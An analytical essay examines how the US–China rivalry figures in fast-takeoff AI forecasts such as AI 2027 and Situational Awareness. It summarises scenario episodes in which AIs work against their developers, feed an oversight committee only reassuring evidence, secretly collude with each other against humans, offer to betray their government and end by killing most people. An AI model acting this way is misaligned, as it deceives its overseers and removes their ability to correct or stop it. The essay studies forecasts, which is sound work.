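# The US–China race in fast-takeoff AI scenarios, and what follows if China does not respond as forecast

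## Scenario forecasts, takeoff and the role of a rival

Since 2024, several former employees of the American company OpenAI and their collaborators have published long accounts, with dates for the main events, of how artificial intelligence might overtake human thinking. In each, companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do. That AI takes over the research that produces its successors, and the research speeds up until it produces superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. China appears as the rival of the United States. In the best-known version, China's leaders recognise the stakes, gather much of the country's computing power into one project, steal an American model and stay close enough behind that Washington is reluctant to slow down.

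Readers can interpret that storyline in two ways. The rivalry may be what makes progress so fast, in which case a late or different Chinese response would change the forecast. Or the speed may come from AI doing AI research, and the rivalry may mainly affect how much risk people accept while it happens. Telling these interpretations apart requires defining some terms and checking what the forecasters claimed.

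### The main scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on a safety team at OpenAI, released the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. According to Lawfare's summary, it argues that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that the first country to reach superintelligence gains a decisive economic and military advantage. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, with China a few months behind. Romeo Dean, a co-author of *AI 2027*, published his own scenario that November, *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Dean, 2025), which he wrote over three Sundays. In it, the decisive period begins in 2032 and either country may come out ahead. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published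 *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

These works make different kinds of claims. Aschenbrenner wrote an argument that includes forecasts. The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction", so governments' failure to follow it does not make it wrong. *AI 2027* and Dean's story are scenario forecasts, so it is fair to judge them by what has happened.

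### What a scenario forecast claims

A scenario forecast is a dated story of one possible future, written as a best guess and meant to be checked against events. To write *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues drafted the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, and they asked critics to publish rival predictions so that people could later see who had been right. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

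Government planners usually consider several scenarios instead of relying on a single best guess. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, describes five plausible futures against which officials can test a policy. This suits planning because such a set is hard to prove wrong. A single best guess is easier to prove wrong, at least in its details, but it is hard to tell which errors matter.

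Lifland discussed this trade-off in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen, and they knew that many of the specifics were unlikely. If a storyline about China has four steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, all four will happen only about 24% of the time, even though each step was more likely than not when the story reached it.

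Lifland also described a second problem, which is that a story built from the most likely event at each point will contain too few surprises. If a startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the more likely outcome will never include it, even though the chance of it happening at least once in two years is slightly better than even. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises.

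Lifland said the authors had tried to write what they thought most likely on certain high-level points, including the timing, the AI's failure to share human goals and the involvement of governments. Government involvement presumably covers Beijing as well as Washington. If so, readers can reasonably hold the authors to the broad claim that China's leadership would make AI a national priority, and care much less about whether it builds a giant datacentre at the Tianwan nuclear plant, as in the story.

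### The most likely year and the median

The title *AI 2027* has caused more confusion than anything else in the document. A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen assigns probabilities to many possible dates, and can summarize them as a single year in more than one way. The modal year is the most likely one, while the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

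The most likely year for AGI to arrive and the median year can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% during 2027, 15% during 2028 and 10% during 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later decades. The most likely single year is 2027, but the cumulative probability is only 30% at the end of 2027 and 45% at the end of 2028, so the median falls in 2029. Forecasts of new technology are often lopsided in this way, because an invention can arrive only a little earlier than expected but may arrive much later.

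*AI 2027* was in roughly this position. When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The team kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and, as Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four in five of the futures the team had in mind.

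The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median and reported the whole difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but measuring the shift from 2027 overstates it by a year. Forecasts have since moved earlier again. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

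The same caution applies to the events in the story. *AI 2027* dates China's moves to fit a takeoff in 2027. A forecaster whose median was 2031 did not, on balance, expect the politics to follow that schedule either.

### Takeoff and the progress multiplier

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. It counts as fast if it lasts no more than a year or two. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an AI that matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and a superintelligence that December. The story's timeline is more definite than the analysis supporting it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gave a median of about one year between those two milestones, but its 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The length of takeoff is also separate from its start date, so a takeoff that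 begins in 2035 could still last only six months.

The superhuman AI researcher arrives partway through. Lifland and colleagues define it roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. From then on, people are no longer the main limit on the speed of research.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster a company's AI research advances with AI help than it would without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain it by asking how many weeks of work without AI would equal one week with it. If the answer is five, the multiplier is 5.

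In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues apply the multiplier to algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capable AI, and not to the supply of chips. With a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress each month, but its overall progress speeds up only about fivefold. This is because they assume that half of ordinary progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate.

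There is now a rough measurement of how much AI is speeding up AI development. Lifland and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in autumn 2026. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Outsiders cannot check much of the basis for METR's estimate because, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

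### Compute, weights, lead and awakening

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI. Forecasters often measure it in equivalents of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, and all of China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that by early 2026 China could raise its research speed by nearly 50% if it stole the weights of OpenBrain's current system. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights they give away, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025.

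A lead is the time the second-placed developer would need to reach the first-placed developer's present level. It is hard to judge from release dates, because a company may hold back its best work. R1 appeared only a month after o1, the OpenAI model it rivalled, but Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably had something comparable in-house for months.

Takeoff also makes an early lead matter more. At a multiplier of 10, one month of the leader's algorithmic work equals ten months of work by a follower without AI help. A follower that starts a month behind will therefore fall further behind unless its own research accelerates too. Stolen weights matter so much in these scenarios because they give the thief the same AI that is speeding up the leader's research.

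In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that a country two years ahead could use its lead to pause for six months during takeoff and check that its systems are safe, but that a country only two months ahead could not do so and stay in front. Such a pause is a deliberate slowdown, a choice by companies or governments to develop AI more slowly than they could.

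An awakening is the point when a government treats advanced general AI as a top national priority and concentrates resources on it. Aschenbrenner wrote of the moment when the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and *AI 2027* has a chapter headed "China Wakes Up", dated mid-2026. But Alexander's post announcing the scenario put China's awakening in early 2027, around the same time as Washington's. The two dates differ by half a year or more, perhaps because one marks the first decision and the other the theft of the weights. A workable test needs both parts of the definition. Speeches about AI without a concentration of resources do not count as an awakening, and neither do chip factory subsidies that the government would have paid anyway.

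Whether China awakens in this sense is a separate question from how it responds. An awakened China might pool its compute, steal, sabotage or negotiate, and a China that never awakens will still respond in some way. *AI 2027* follows one of these possible responses.

### Three things "the race drives takeoff" can mean

In a race dynamic, each side moves faster or takes more risk because it fears the other will get there first. People who say this dynamic drives takeoff may be making any of three claims.

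The first claim is that rivalry starts the push toward automated AI research. In *AI 2027*'s version, OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research because it wants to win "twin arms races", one against China and one against its American competitors. The second race weakens the case for China's importance here, since a company with strong domestic competitors or a large market to win has enough reason to automate its research even if China does nothing.

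The speed claim is that rivalry makes research go faster once it is under way. A frightened government might give its leading company more compute or remove regulations, and a company might skip safety checks that take weeks. Aschenbrenner warned that China could overtake the United States by stealing the weights of an automated researcher and then proceeding with less caution. The claim is hard to test because nobody can directly observe how fast research would have gone without the rival. The speed of takeoff can also affect the race, and in Dean's story it helps decide who wins. A fast takeoff, set off by a new kind of algorithm, favours the United States, while a slow one gives China time to use its advantages in robots, manufacturing and numbers of researchers to edge ahead.

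One claim about rivalry is that it prevents anyone from stopping AI development. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is working against them, and a committee of company and government figures votes on whether to slow down while China is only months behind. In the ending its authors thought more likely, the committee votes to continue. AI research is already automated and very fast by then, so China could influence the vote even if competition with it had not started or sped up that research.

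Each claim can hold without the other two. A company might start automating its research to beat a foreign competitor, but algorithms and chips might then set the pace, and the company could stop once the competitor drops out. Or commercial motives might start the work and government money might later shorten it by a few months, but the two countries could still agree to halt. It is just as possible that rivalry plays no part until the first serious warning, when it becomes the reason nobody acts on it.

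The claims also depend on China to different degrees. The speed claim depends largely on how much compute China and the United States actually add, what China steals, and which precautions each side drops. The no-halt claim depends much less on what China actually does, because it rests on what the people voting in Washington believe about China. An exaggerated belief would have the same effect as an accurate one, at least until someone corrected it.

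The forecasters found it hard to write a scenario that contradicted the no-halt claim, but they have not treated the claim as certain. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried for some time to write an ending with a slowdown longer than two or three months, and had trouble finding geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. Fifteen months after *AI 2027* appeared, most of the same people published a scenario in which the US and China hold back superintelligence for ten years. They called it the least bad plan they knew of, and plausible enough to aim for.

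## What AI 2027 expects China to do

In *AI 2027*, China's leading AI company is DeepCent, a fictional stand-in for real developers such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. Its American counterpart, OpenBrain, builds a series of models called Agent-1 to Agent-5, each doing more of the research that produces the next. China's storyline begins in mid-2026 and splits in October 2027 into two endings. As of December 2026, only the first of its main dates has passed.

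### Mid-2026: pooling the country's compute

In AI 2027, China starts out short of chips, with 12% of the world's AI compute. That is equivalent to 3 million H100s, twice what it had a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million H100 equivalents it added, about 800,000 come from Huawei's domestic chips, 450,000 from smuggled Nvidia chips and 250,000 from legal imports. The domestic chips are about three years behind the best that Taiwan makes for American companies. DeepCent does impressive work with limited compute, but its models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best.

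In AI 2027, China's General Secretary at first avoids a big push on AI because he prefers manufacturing and distrusts software companies. He begins to nationalise AI research after hawks in the Communist Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race. The companies initially share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own projects. By the end of the year they are sharing model weights and dividing tasks among their datacentres, and over the following months the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute from the start, and more than 80% of new chips go to a single protected site at the Tianwan nuclear plant.

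The pooling matters more than the number of chips. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects China's share of world compute to stay at 12 or 13% until the end of 2027, but far more of it to go into building AGI. Dean estimated that Chinese AGI projects used 2 or 3% of the world's compute in late 2024, and forecast 12% by the end of 2027. The AGI projects' share therefore grows four- to sixfold, even though China as a whole does not gain on the United States. The leading American company's share rises from about 5% to 20% over the same period.

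The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that an AI project's strength depends on how much compute it can use itself, so a country with fewer chips could catch up, or even lead, by concentrating them better. The AI Futures Project assumed that China would put about 10% of the world's compute into its national project and that the largest American project would have 15–20%. That leaves the United States with only a modest advantage, because its remaining compute is spread among competing companies.

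Dean labelled the estimates of chip production and distribution "uncertain but informed". Much less evidence supports the prediction that China will decide to pool the chips. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicts that China will start unifying its AI companies around mid-2026, but offers no evidence for that date comparable to the data on chips.

Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that their forecast becomes much less certain after 2026. Through 2026, they mostly extend existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 AI starts to accelerate its own development, and they think progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario. China's awakening falls in the earlier period, which they considered better grounded, but extending those trends cannot predict when a government will change its mind.

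### February 2027: the theft of Agent-2

In AI 2027, China's spies have been collecting OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years. Model weights are harder to steal because they fill several terabytes on a well-guarded server. Chinese planners also expect to succeed only once, since OpenBrain will probably notice the theft and tighten its security. They can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk losing their chance to get in.

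AI 2027 expects China to wait until OpenBrain has Agent-2 before stealing a model. OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027, and it triples the speed of the company's algorithmic progress. China's leaders order the theft in February, and with an insider's help it takes less than two hours. OpenBrain detects the transfer and tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has cut the Tianwan site off from outside networks and moved 40% of its AI compute there. Both countries then reposition forces around Taiwan.

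Much of this conflict takes place on computers. Alexander explains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he expects hacking to be one of the first AI skills to matter in geopolitics, partly because AI is improving so quickly at coding. In the story, Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once.

Dean's case for the theft starts with the number of people who can reach the weights. In late 2024, perhaps 1,000 employees of a leading American company worked with them in their daily research, and Dean expected companies to keep access broad through 2025 because it helped the work. Dean also polled participants at an AI security workshop in November 2024, and 21 of the 27 who answered agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. The poll is better evidence for a theft by some state than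 for the one in the scenario, because the question did not mention China and allowed almost three more years. People who attend security workshops may also worry about theft more than most.

AI 2027 then has the US government discover the theft straight away, which has weaker support. In a second poll, ten participants put the chance that the government would discover a 2027 theft within a month at about 47%. Dean raised this estimate somewhat because officials in the scenario are watching AI companies closely. If the theft had gone undetected, China would still have had the model, but the White House would have had nothing to retaliate for.

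Dean's estimates also show how much the stolen model helps, and for how long. They follow the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

| | Dec 2026 | April 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's progress multiplier | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent's progress multiplier | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| OpenBrain's multiplier divided by DeepCent's | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Slowdown of DeepCent from American sabotage | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
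| Slowdown of OpenBrain from Chinese sabotage | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The theft nearly triples DeepCent's multiplier by April, but OpenBrain's rises too, so the ratio between them barely changes. By August OpenBrain is pulling away. Sabotage explains only part of this. If American attacks cut DeepCent's December multiplier by 40%, to 200, it would have been about 333 without them, still only a third of OpenBrain's. AI 2027 attributes the widening gap mainly to China's shortage of compute.

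### August 2027: two months behind

By August China has 10% of the world's AI compute, OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. China's one advantage is centralisation. In the main text, DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute, although a footnote implies closer to 75%. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has a multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25.

DeepCent works at less than half OpenBrain's speed but is only two months behind, because OpenBrain's own multiplier was 10 as recently as June. DeepCent is following roughly the same path two months later, though the gap widens to three months by November.

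OpenBrain's two-month lead over China in August 2027 is worth about four times as much research as its six-month lead in mid-2026, because AI is speeding up its algorithmic progress far more. In mid-2026 that progress is about 1.5 times faster with AI, so the six-month lead is worth about nine months of ordinary research. Between June and August 2027 the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so the two-month lead is worth nearly three years.

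American officials start to wonder whether a six-month lead would leave an opponent defenceless. They tighten controls on chip exports and wiretap OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. From then on, DeepCent has to train its models without stealing from OpenBrain. The White House also prepares two plans in case China threatens the American lead. Under the first, the government would take datacentres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The second, a last resort, is to use military force against Chinese datacentres.

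In AI 2027, doves in Beijing suggest another attempt to steal model weights, while hawks want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of America's AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty because it is falling behind. This effort fails because the US government would rather extend its lead than negotiate.

### October 2027: six votes to four

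In September OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, is working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo the following month. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China joins them, along with India, Israel and Russia. The US government responds by putting its own officials on a new committee to oversee OpenBrain.

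The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the project depends on this one model, and that if it is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend), it could eventually take control. Their opponents call the evidence inconclusive and point out that DeepCent is only two months behind. They think the United States could slow down safely only if it crippled the Chinese project, probably with physical attacks, or reached a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme and unlikely to them. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with some extra training and monitoring.

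China raises the idea of a treaty in August, and Washington does not take it up. By October China is publicly calling for a pause. Nothing in AI 2027 suggests that anyone on the committee has tried to find out whether China is bluffing, whether it would cheat on an agreement, or whether a treaty is in fact unlikely.

In the alternative ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public anger and its members' own fears about Agent-4. Two members changing sides would reverse the result. China is two months behind in both endings, so AI 2027 apparently assumes that the argument from rivalry could win a narrow majority but might also lose.

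### The race ending

By November, OpenBrain has built Agent-5 and DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty to pause development. He fears that the United States could soon use its AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also convinced him that advanced AI may be misaligned. Most Americans want their government to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

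The committee hears that the United States cannot stop because China is too close, and a month later the President hears that it should not stop because China is too far behind. Since the conclusion stayed the same when the gap changed by a month, it is doubtful that the size of the lead ever decided the matter, at least in this ending.

The refusal is also poor evidence of what a real government would do, because by then Agent-5 is influencing the people in charge. It makes sure the committee sees reassuring evidence and nothing that might persuade it to stop. AI 2027 does not say how much this affects the President's answer.

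During 2028 each country's AI tells its own military that the other side is building terrifying new weapons. Both governments respond by giving their AIs more control and building large robot armies. Meanwhile, the two AIs have secretly agreed to help each other against humans. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace settlement under which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor. That successor serves the AIs' interests and kills almost everyone in 2030.

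### The slowdown ending

When the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. To compensate, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five next-largest American developers. Their leaders agree in return for a role in the combined project, and OpenBrain buys most of their compute. It now has half the world's compute, five times as much as DeepCent.

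In December the two countries' models are about equally capable, but China can see that it will soon fall behind again. It wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspection agency.

AI 2027's appendix on verification describes several ways to check that each country is keeping its word. The simplest is to have inspectors confirm that chips are switched off. This is reliable, but both countries would have to leave an enormous amount of hardware idle. Another is to fit chips with tamper-resistant devices that report how the chips are being used. Either country might still hide some chips, but a secret datacentre with 5% of the former compute could do research only about 5% as fast, which might be tolerable for a while. AI 2027 expects politics to be a bigger obstacle than technology.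 In the scenario, the two governments agree on nothing because neither wants to look as if it is giving in and neither fully trusts the checks.

In January 2028, China faces the problem that the American committee faced the previous October. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned, but it cannot slow down without losing more ground. The party orders DeepCent to adopt a quick solution, which fails. In February, the American President could seek a compromise but instead chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose".

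A treaty finally comes in July 2028, after DeepCent's AI secretly offers to betray China. DeepCent's AI and OpenBrain's AI, which by now is aligned with its American controllers, divide the resources of space between them and write a public peace treaty. Both governments accept it and begin replacing their chips with new ones that can run only an AI built to enforce the treaty. This protects against cheating, because a country that broke the treaty partway through the replacement would have to fight the part of its own computer network that was already enforcing it. Around 2030 the AIs help overthrow the Chinese Communist Party in a bloodless coup.

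Neither ending includes a US–China deal that people negotiated without AI. The authors recommend neither course. They wrote the slowdown ending by asking how humans might most plausibly keep control, starting from the same crisis in October 2027. Their later plan, *AI 2040*, puts an agreement first. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls a joint system of AI regulation with China the plan's linchpin.

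Kokotajlo and colleagues are less confident in the endings than in the events leading up to them. For the period after October 2027, they are guessing at the strategies of AIs more capable than any person, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They explored many other branches and say they are not particularly attached to this one.

### What each event changes

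Some of these events speed up or slow down research, some change the gap between the two countries, and others are choices that people could have made differently. The table gives each event's main effect.

| Date | Event | Main effect | What happens as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China starts pooling its researchers and compute | Speed of research | DeepCent has more compute to work with |
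| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Size of the lead | DeepCent goes from about six months behind to two by August |
| February 2027 | The US launches cyberattacks on DeepCent | Speed of research | Sabotage slows DeepCent by about 3% in April and 40% in December |
| February 2027 | Both countries move forces around Taiwan | Human decision | Tension rises, with no direct effect on research |
| August 2027 | The US tightens chip controls and catches the last spy | Size of the lead | DeepCent must train its own models and is likely to fall further behind |
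| August 2027 | The US does not take up China's treaty proposal | Human decision | The race continues without talks |
| October 2027 | The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Human decision | OpenBrain continues at almost full speed |
| November 2027, race ending | The US refuses China's concessions | Human decision | Neither country pauses |
| November 2027, slowdown ending | The US merges its leading AGI projects | Speed of research | OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50% |
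| December 2027, slowdown ending | The two countries fail to agree on a slowdown | Human decision | China continues with a model it suspects is unsafe |
| July 2028, slowdown ending | Both governments accept a treaty written by their AIs | Human decision | The arms race ends |

Some events belong in more than one category. The theft, for example, also speeds up DeepCent's research and affects human decisions by convincing American officials that they are in an arms race.

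Before the October vote, nothing China does gives OpenBrain more chips or a higher multiplier. If anything, China slows OpenBrain a little. After the theft, OpenBrain restricts its datacentres' internet connections and removes some employees who fail security checks, and both measures slow its progress slightly, as does Chinese sabotage.

The rivalry with China contributes to OpenBrain's original decision to automate research. After that, it pushes American research forward only once, in the slowdown ending, when fear of losing the lead causes American projects to merge. Otherwise, China affects the pace mainly by giving Americans a reason not to slow down. This can make a large difference, since in the slowdown ending the research speedup falls from 70 times with Agent-4 to 20 times with the model that replaces it.

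## The view that rivalry sets the pace

In *AI 2027*, China has little effect on how fast OpenBrain works. Other writers think rivalry matters much more, because superintelligence would be such a powerful weapon that neither the US nor China could let the other have it first. They expect that once both governments understand this, each will put state resources behind AI and drop any precaution that slows it down. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes this case most fully.

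Aschenbrenner expects rivalry to set the pace only after commercial development has alerted governments to AGI. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that China's leaders will notice AGI only after years of dramatic progress, as AI companies' revenue soars and AI begins to replace software engineers. He expects rivalry to take over in about 2026 or 2027, when, he predicts in *The Project*, a later chapter, "the mood in Washington will become somber".

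He bases this on four premises: superintelligence would decide a war, China could compete to build it, the US government would take over the American effort, and only a comfortable lead would leave time for safety.

### A decisive military advantage

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons and sensors. He expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive.

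At ten years of progress per year, a two-year lead amounts to 20 years, which just reaches the Gulf War range. A two-month lead amounts to only about 20 months. Aschenbrenner suggests that months could still be enough in a very fast takeoff, because a few months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it, and the leader could then disable its rival's forces by hacking, before building any new weapons. This version of the premise assumes that AI research has already become extremely fast. Rivalry doesn't explain that speed, which would itself be the reason the rivals were so frightened.

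*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Its holders expect automated research to widen any initial lead until nobody can catch up, and the leader to turn that lead into weapons. They also assume that the leader can control what it builds. This would give the leader what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes him as defining the term as enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination".

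Nuclear weapons are the hardest test for this idea. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, stress the second strike, a country's ability to retaliate after an enemy hits first, which they think most discussions of conquest by AGI leave out. Aschenbrenner does address it. He thinks better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through.

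Two researchers whose interview Rodriguez summarises think this is much less likely. An attacker cannot rehearse a first strike against the real target, so it could never be nearly certain of success. Some command bunkers are also 700 metres underground. The researchers think the most plausible route is a cyberattack on the links between leaders and their weapons. But even a strike that was 95% effective would not change the stakes. If that means destroying 95 of every 100 warheads, a country with 600 would have 30 left.

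Military superiority also does not guarantee that a country gets what it wants. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the "wonder weapons" AGI might produce would change war dramatically, but leave several limits on a powerful state's ability to turn force into political results. Saddam Hussein, for example, stayed in power for 12 years after his defeat in the Gulf War. AGI's applications would also have to become part of military capabilities before AGI could bring strategic surprise, according to Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*.

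Some analysts doubt that being first is the right thing to measure. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that the gap in capabilities matters instead, because there is no finish line at which a one-week lead brings supremacy. On this view, China would probably keep its power if its AI always remained nearly as good as America's, though the paper allows that automated research could quickly turn a small gap into a large one. *Superpowers and AGI*, a framework published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers the mechanisms by which either Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. It leaves open the possibility that a country builds the best AI and still loses influence.

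This broader approach has some historical support. A paper from OpenAI on international security argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. For example, it cites the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough for finding longitude at sea, which began as an aid to commercial navigation and later extended the reach of European navies. Such advantages can be enormous, but they tend to build over many years, which gives rivals time to copy them.

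If governments did come to believe that the leader could gain a decisive advantage, they would have a strong reason to prevent it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence on this basis, called mutual assured AI malfunction. Any country that bid for dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage its AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* explains that the methods range from secretly degrading training runs to physically damaging AI infrastructure. Rivalry would then slow the leader down. Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to strike first, but he treats them as another reason to get further ahead.

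The premise is plausible for a lead of several years, but for a lead of a few months it requires a very fast takeoff and a way to counter nuclear retaliation that nobody could test in advance.

### China after an awakening

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Chinese AI companies were at best comparable to America's second tier. He compared China to Google in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and OpenAI seemed far ahead. Google had not yet made a serious bet on this kind of AI, but a year and a half later it was competing strongly.

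He thought China could catch up by building more and stealing what it could not invent. Huawei's 910B chip seemed to be only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar. He argued that China could afford to use less efficient chips, since chips make up 50–60% of the cost of a datacentre and manufacturing is a small part of a chip's price. He expected electricity to become the main constraint on the largest datacentres, and China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

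*AI 2027* is less optimistic about China's hardware, and in its scenario DeepCent falls behind even after the theft. The disagreement is largely about whether chips or electricity will run short first. If chips do, a China that had woken up to AGI could reach it sooner without ever putting much pressure on the leading American developer.

Aschenbrenner admits that Beijing might be incompetent, or might see AI as a threat to the Communist Party and regulate it heavily. He says only that America should "operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese effort. That may be a sensible way to plan for a dangerous possibility, but it is weak evidence that China will make such an effort.

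### The government project

Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people like it. He thinks private companies cannot protect model weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service, and that Washington will not let a CEO control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. The discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American AI companies might trigger the project, much as the theft of Agent-2 is the trigger in *AI 2027*.

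Aschenbrenner suggests that AI companies could join the project without being nationalised. They might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. In his account, rivalry would speed up research mainly through this project. He also wants strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom for researchers to leave, which would slow research down.

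American officials have described AI as a race. In its 2024 annual report, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In July 2025, the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the AI Race", with more than 90 policy actions. Trump declared at the launch that "America is going to win it", CIO Dive reported. That November, he signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific research by unifying the country's AI infrastructure. The order places the United States in a decisive technological race, according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. Members of Congress use similar language. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* that Brian Mast, the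 chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks were worried about China eroding America's lead.

In practice, the administration has left AI development to private companies. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use eight leading AI companies' systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI and national security. The next month, Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

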